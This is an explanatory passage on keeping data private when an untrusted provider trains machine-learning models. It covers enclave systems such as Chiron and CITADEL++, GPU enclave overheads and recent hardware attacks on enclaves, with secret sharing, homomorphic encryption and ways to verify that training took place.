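Hunt and colleagues designed Chiron for this case. The provider's secret code runs in a sandbox, a program that confines other programs, and the sandbox runs in the enclave. The sandbox is public, so the clinic can have it inspected. While starting up, the provider's code may use the network, for example to fetch its latest settings. Once it requests the customer's data, the sandbox cuts off the code's access to the network and storage.

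The secret code can analyze the data and choose a suitable model, but it leaves the training to Theano, a public machine-learning framework that sits inside the enclave but outside the sandbox. Theano turns the secret code's description of the model into fast machine code and trains the model on batches that the secret code supplies. Hunt and colleagues divided the work this way because the sandbox must check all code before loading it, so it cannot let an untrusted program generate new code later. They could have confined Theano as well, but this kind of sandbox had slowed other programs by up to 43%.

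For larger datasets, Chiron uses several training enclaves and another to combine their updates, much like the server in joint training. The provider cannot read the messages between them, but it can see when they are sent. A malicious program could leak a diagnosis bit by bit by sending an update early to mean 1 and late to mean 0. Chiron therefore sends messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, whether or not an enclave has finished its current batch.

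When training ends, Chiron encrypts the model with the customer's key and uses another enclave to answer the customer's queries, so the provider cannot read the model or its answers.

### What Chiron cost

The table shows accuracy and training time on the CIFAR-10 photographs. "Free timing" means enclaves exchanged updates whenever they were ready, so the timing leak remains.

| Enclaves | Ordinary training | Chiron, free timing | Chiron, three fixed exchanges per iteration | Chiron, one fixed exchange per iteration |
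|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.56%, 9.70 h | 89.38%, 10.07 h | 89.17%, 9.92 h | 88.98%, 9.69 h |
| 4 | 88.89%, 6.09 h | 88.97%, 6.86 h | 88.38%, 6.59 h | 88.07%, 6.74 h |
| 8 | 88.52%, 3.14 h | 88.28%, 3.79 h | 86.66%, 3.91 h | 81.09%, 3.73 h |

With free timing, Chiron was between 4% and about 20% slower than ordinary training. Fixed timing mainly reduced accuracy, because a finished update has to wait for the next exchange while the other enclaves work from older parameters. With eight enclaves and one exchange per iteration, accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points.

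A larger test used 250,000 ImageNet photographs, 16 enclaves and a network with 6 million parameters. Chiron's model reached 52.41% accuracy, compared with 55.12% for ordinary training. The paper is inconsistent about training time. According to the text, Chiron was 16% slower, and the estimated computing bill was $43.12, up from $36.19 for ordinary training. But the results table lists 38.85 hours for Chiron and 39.83 for ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 results make a slowdown more believable.

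These times are partly estimates, because Chiron needed a version of SGX, Intel's enclave technology, that no processor on sale yet had. Hunt and colleagues counted the events that would force the processor to leave the enclave and added three to four microseconds for each. Enclaves at the time were limited to 128 megabytes of memory, and GPUs, the processors that do most neural-network training, did not support them.

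Chiron does not close every timing leak. The secret code decides how many training steps to run, so it can hide a message in that number or in the total training time. Hunt and colleagues estimate the leak at dozens of bits. That is enough for only a few pixels of an X-ray, but a single bit can reveal whether a particular patient tested positive. The customer could reduce this leak by fixing the number of steps in advance.

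The operating system can also track which pages of memory an enclave uses, and other researchers had reconstructed words and images from such patterns. The usual defence is to write code whose memory use does not depend on the data, but a customer cannot check for this if the code is secret.

### Letting the model leave

Chiron suits a clinic that wants a model for its own use, but not a biotech company that needs hospitals' data to improve its drug-design model and wants the model back. CITADEL++, a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues, is designed for this second kind of customer. It splits training between a secret program and an open one.

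A separate enclave processes each hospital's records, and another enclave updates the model. A sandbox lets only gradients with noise added by the open program pass between the enclaves, so the company can receive the finished model.

CITADEL++ puts a whole virtual machine in each enclave, which lets it use GPUs but makes attestation harder. Standard attestation mostly covers what is in a virtual machine's memory when it starts, so it can miss a program that someone has replaced on the disk. Chen and colleagues extend attestation to the disk images that hold their sandbox and privacy code. A key service in a separate enclave holds the hospitals' decryption keys and releases them only to enclaves that run the right code with the agreed settings.

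The sandbox added 3.6% overhead to training a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Chen and colleagues report that the full system was about as efficient as joint training without these protections. They assume that the enclaves are secure.

### Enclaves on GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can work as enclaves. The design treats only the inside of the GPU's package and the inside of its controlling processor's package as secure, so the two chips encrypt everything they send each other. Training on several GPUs involves a lot of this traffic, because the GPUs must add up their gradients at every step.

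Early estimates of the slowdown were discouraging. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without the trusted execution environment (TEE). GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long. Each training step sent its gradients in 142 separate exchanges, and each exchange needed 12 rounds of encryption or decryption, for a total of 1,704. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown to 3.03 times.

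NVIDIA had not released the drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software, which they had checked against a single real GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance of the real encryption on a machine with eight B200s.

| Model | Ordinary step | Protected step | Extra time |
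|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but they changed only the protection between runs and also report the unflattering 8-bit result. The newer hardware probably explains much of the improvement. The GPT-2 test was also a hard case, because each GPU processed only one text per step, so it had little to compute between exchanges.

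For the clinic, a machine with eight GPUs is plenty, and the 10–13% overhead is modest. The overhead of training across many machines is still unclear. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protected mode blocks the direct route from a GPU's memory to the network, so data must pass through the main processor at roughly 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. At that speed, a 14-gigabyte update from a model with 7 billion parameters takes 1.4 seconds just to leave the GPU.

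### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

Researchers keep breaking enclaves, which is now a more serious objection to them than slowness. They succeed partly because of a decision the manufacturers made when they moved enclaves from PCs to servers.

Intel's PC enclaves encrypted the same data differently on every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on its servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. On a server, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the text can still recognise it when it repeats. If a memory location holds either "positive" or "negative", the eavesdropper needs to learn only once which encrypted text stands for which.

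Chuang and colleagues built an eavesdropping device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and fitted it between a memory module and its slot. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks showed was fully up to date. They could then sign attestations for programs that ran with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

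A stolen key is more dangerous than a break-in at one server, because a dishonest provider could buy one machine, take its key and use it to make any other computer appear to have a secure enclave. The clinic might then send its X-rays to a computer that has no enclave.

Server enclaves also cannot check whether data in memory is current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a $159 device that makes a memory module ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old contents as if they were new. On TDX, Intel's enclaves for virtual machines, they blocked the writes that should have cleared a table of memory addresses. Entries they had prepared stayed in the table and gave them access to any address. They could then read another customer's virtual machine, or give a machine of their own the fingerprint of a trusted one. An optional stronger mode stops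 attackers from reading the other machine but not from forging the fingerprint.

Other attacks need no device on the memory. AMD's processors keep a table that records who owns each page of memory, and a security chip fills it in at start-up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the Mior attack, which sends those entries to a graphics card instead. The card returns them when the chip checks, so start-up seems normal, but part of the real table stays blank and the hypervisor can rewrite the protections. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the researchers tested only one processor model.

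| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Control of the operating system and a device on the memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and a short visit to fit a device | Access to Intel-protected memory; forged attestations |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Access to AMD-protected memory; forged attestations |
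| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | A disk-encryption key and other data from an AMD virtual machine |

On an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret behind the chip's attestation keys using software alone.

#### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD treat physical and software attacks differently. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel could not fix its current processors anyway, because no software update can change how they encrypt memory.

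Mior is within the scope of AMD's security model, which assumes that the attacker controls the start-up firmware. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers further firmware in November and December. Customers then have to wait for the server makers to release it.

Intel also responded to an attack that infers secrets from an enclave's memory use. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent the attack. This advice is reasonable for a customer who runs public code, but it does not help a Chiron customer, who cannot see how the provider wrote the program. NVIDIA's security model also excludes side channels, as Lee and colleagues note.

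#### Whose data centre is it?

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that attacks requiring someone to install a device can be left out of scope because cloud companies guard their buildings. But if the clinic's untrusted provider owns the data centre, the guards work for the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention the risks of rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement.

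The clinic is better off if the company that writes the code rents its machines from a separate cloud company. The code's author then has no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company has no part in writing the code. The clinic must still make sure that its data goes to the cloud company's building and not to a computer with a stolen key. Chuang and colleagues say that some enclave users have begun to check a machine's location or accept only processors from an approved list.

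### Computing on shares

A customer can avoid enclaves by splitting its data into shares held by two companies that promise not to collude. The previous section showed how each company can multiply its share of a hidden number by a known number. In training, the model's parameters are hidden too, so the companies have to multiply two hidden numbers.

Suppose the clinic's patient has a severity score x of 2 and the model's parameter w is 3. Someone both companies trust, possibly the clinic, also gives them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab.

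| | Company 1's share | Company 2's share | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| w | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| b | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| a·b | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The companies subtract and reveal two differences, x − a = −3 and w − b = −1. These give nothing away, because a and b are random and nobody else knows them. The product they want is

w·x = a·b + (x − a)·b + (w − b)·a + (x − a)·(w − b)

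which is 20 − 12 − 5 + 3 = 6. Each company can work out its own part from its shares and the two differences. Company 1 gets −6 and company 2 gets 12, which add up to 6.

Every multiplication needs new random numbers, because reusing the random number *a* would reveal the difference between two patients' scores. The companies also have to exchange messages for each multiplication. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored as 8-byte numbers, each company would send 56 gigabytes per training step just to mask the parameters. ReLU adds more communication, because checking whether a hidden number is negative takes several more exchanges. Some protocols with three companies require less communication, but the clinic then has to find a third company that will keep its promise.

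### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one company. Unlike the additive kind used to sum updates, it lets the provider multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them. A toy version shows how this works and why it is slow.

The clinic's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001. For example, 2 becomes 2 + 30 + 7,007 = 7,039, and 3 becomes 3 + 10 + 5,005 = 5,018. To decrypt, the clinic divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

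The provider multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 35,321,702. The remainder is 416, which gives the correct answer, 6. If the provider multiplies by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 416 × 13 = 5,408. That is larger than the key, so the clinic gets 403 and reads 3 instead of 8, the last digit of 6 × 3.

Each multiplication makes the random part larger, until the answer comes out wrong. Real schemes use very large keys and regularly refresh the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computing. They also have to approximate functions such as ReLU with additions and multiplications. Training is much harder than using a finished model because each step starts from the result of the one before, which creates long chains of multiplications.

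In 2018 Hunt and colleagues knew of no practical way to train a deep network on encrypted data. In 2024 Chen and colleagues wrote that homomorphic encryption and secret sharing could handle only small datasets and models. CITADEL++ ran up to 543 times as fast on ordinary processors, and 113 times as fast on GPUs, as the best earlier privacy-preserving systems they compared it with. The clinic therefore has to choose between enclaves, which are fast but have repeatedly been broken by researchers, and cryptography, which offers stronger protection but is too slow for most of the models the clinic would want.

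### Proving that the training took place

None of these methods for hiding data guarantees that the provider does the work it was paid for. A provider that learns nothing about the encrypted X-rays it processes could still stop training halfway and charge for the full run. Hunt and colleagues leave this problem to the customer, who tests the finished model on records held back from training. This test shows whether the model is good enough, but not whether the provider followed the agreed procedure.

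The customer can check the training by repeating part of it. The provider divides the run into 1,000 segments and commits to a fingerprint of the parameters at the end of each. The customer then picks some segments at random, reruns them and compares the results. If the provider faked 100 segments, checking 22 would expose it about 90% of the time. If it faked only one, the chance would be 2.2%, and one segment may be enough to insert something harmful. The comparison also has to allow small differences, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and a careful provider could hide tampering within them.

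To rerun a segment, the customer needs the training code, which the provider may want to keep secret. The provider can instead give the customer a zero-knowledge proof. It commits to its code and to the data, then proves that each set of parameters follows from the previous one, without revealing the code or the data. The proof has to cover every calculation in the run, so producing it takes far more computation than the training.

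Proof that a provider ran the agreed program exactly does not protect the data if that program hides X-rays in the model. The customer therefore needs to keep the data secret, check that the provider ran the agreed program, and know what the program does. Running public code in an attested enclave meets all three needs with reasonable overhead, as long as nobody forges the attestation.

### Joint training on an attested server

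A server for joint training can also run in an enclave. Google runs a published program this way in confidential federated computations, the system behind its newest keyboard models.

This solves several problems that participants had with an untrusted server. If the attested program sends everyone the same unaltered model, the company cannot plant trap weights or give one phone a special version. Participants can also check that the program adds noise, which they previously had to take on trust. Fake participants also become less useful, because the enclave adds all the noise, so they have no shares of it to leave out.

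Few participants can check any of this themselves. An expert can read the published program to see how it clips updates and adds noise. To confirm that Google's servers run it, the expert also has to build the program from its source and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestations. Everyone else relies on such experts, and on the phone's software to refuse any other program. Google supplies the keyboard app, so someone also has to check that the app refuses other programs.

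Even a correct attestation may come from a different machine than the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverts a connection after the user has checked a legitimate server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

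A broken enclave would also expose more than a broken masking protocol. Secure aggregation hides updates, and an attacker who saw them would still have to reconstruct what people typed. In Google's new system, phones upload the training data itself, so anyone who got into the enclave could read it.
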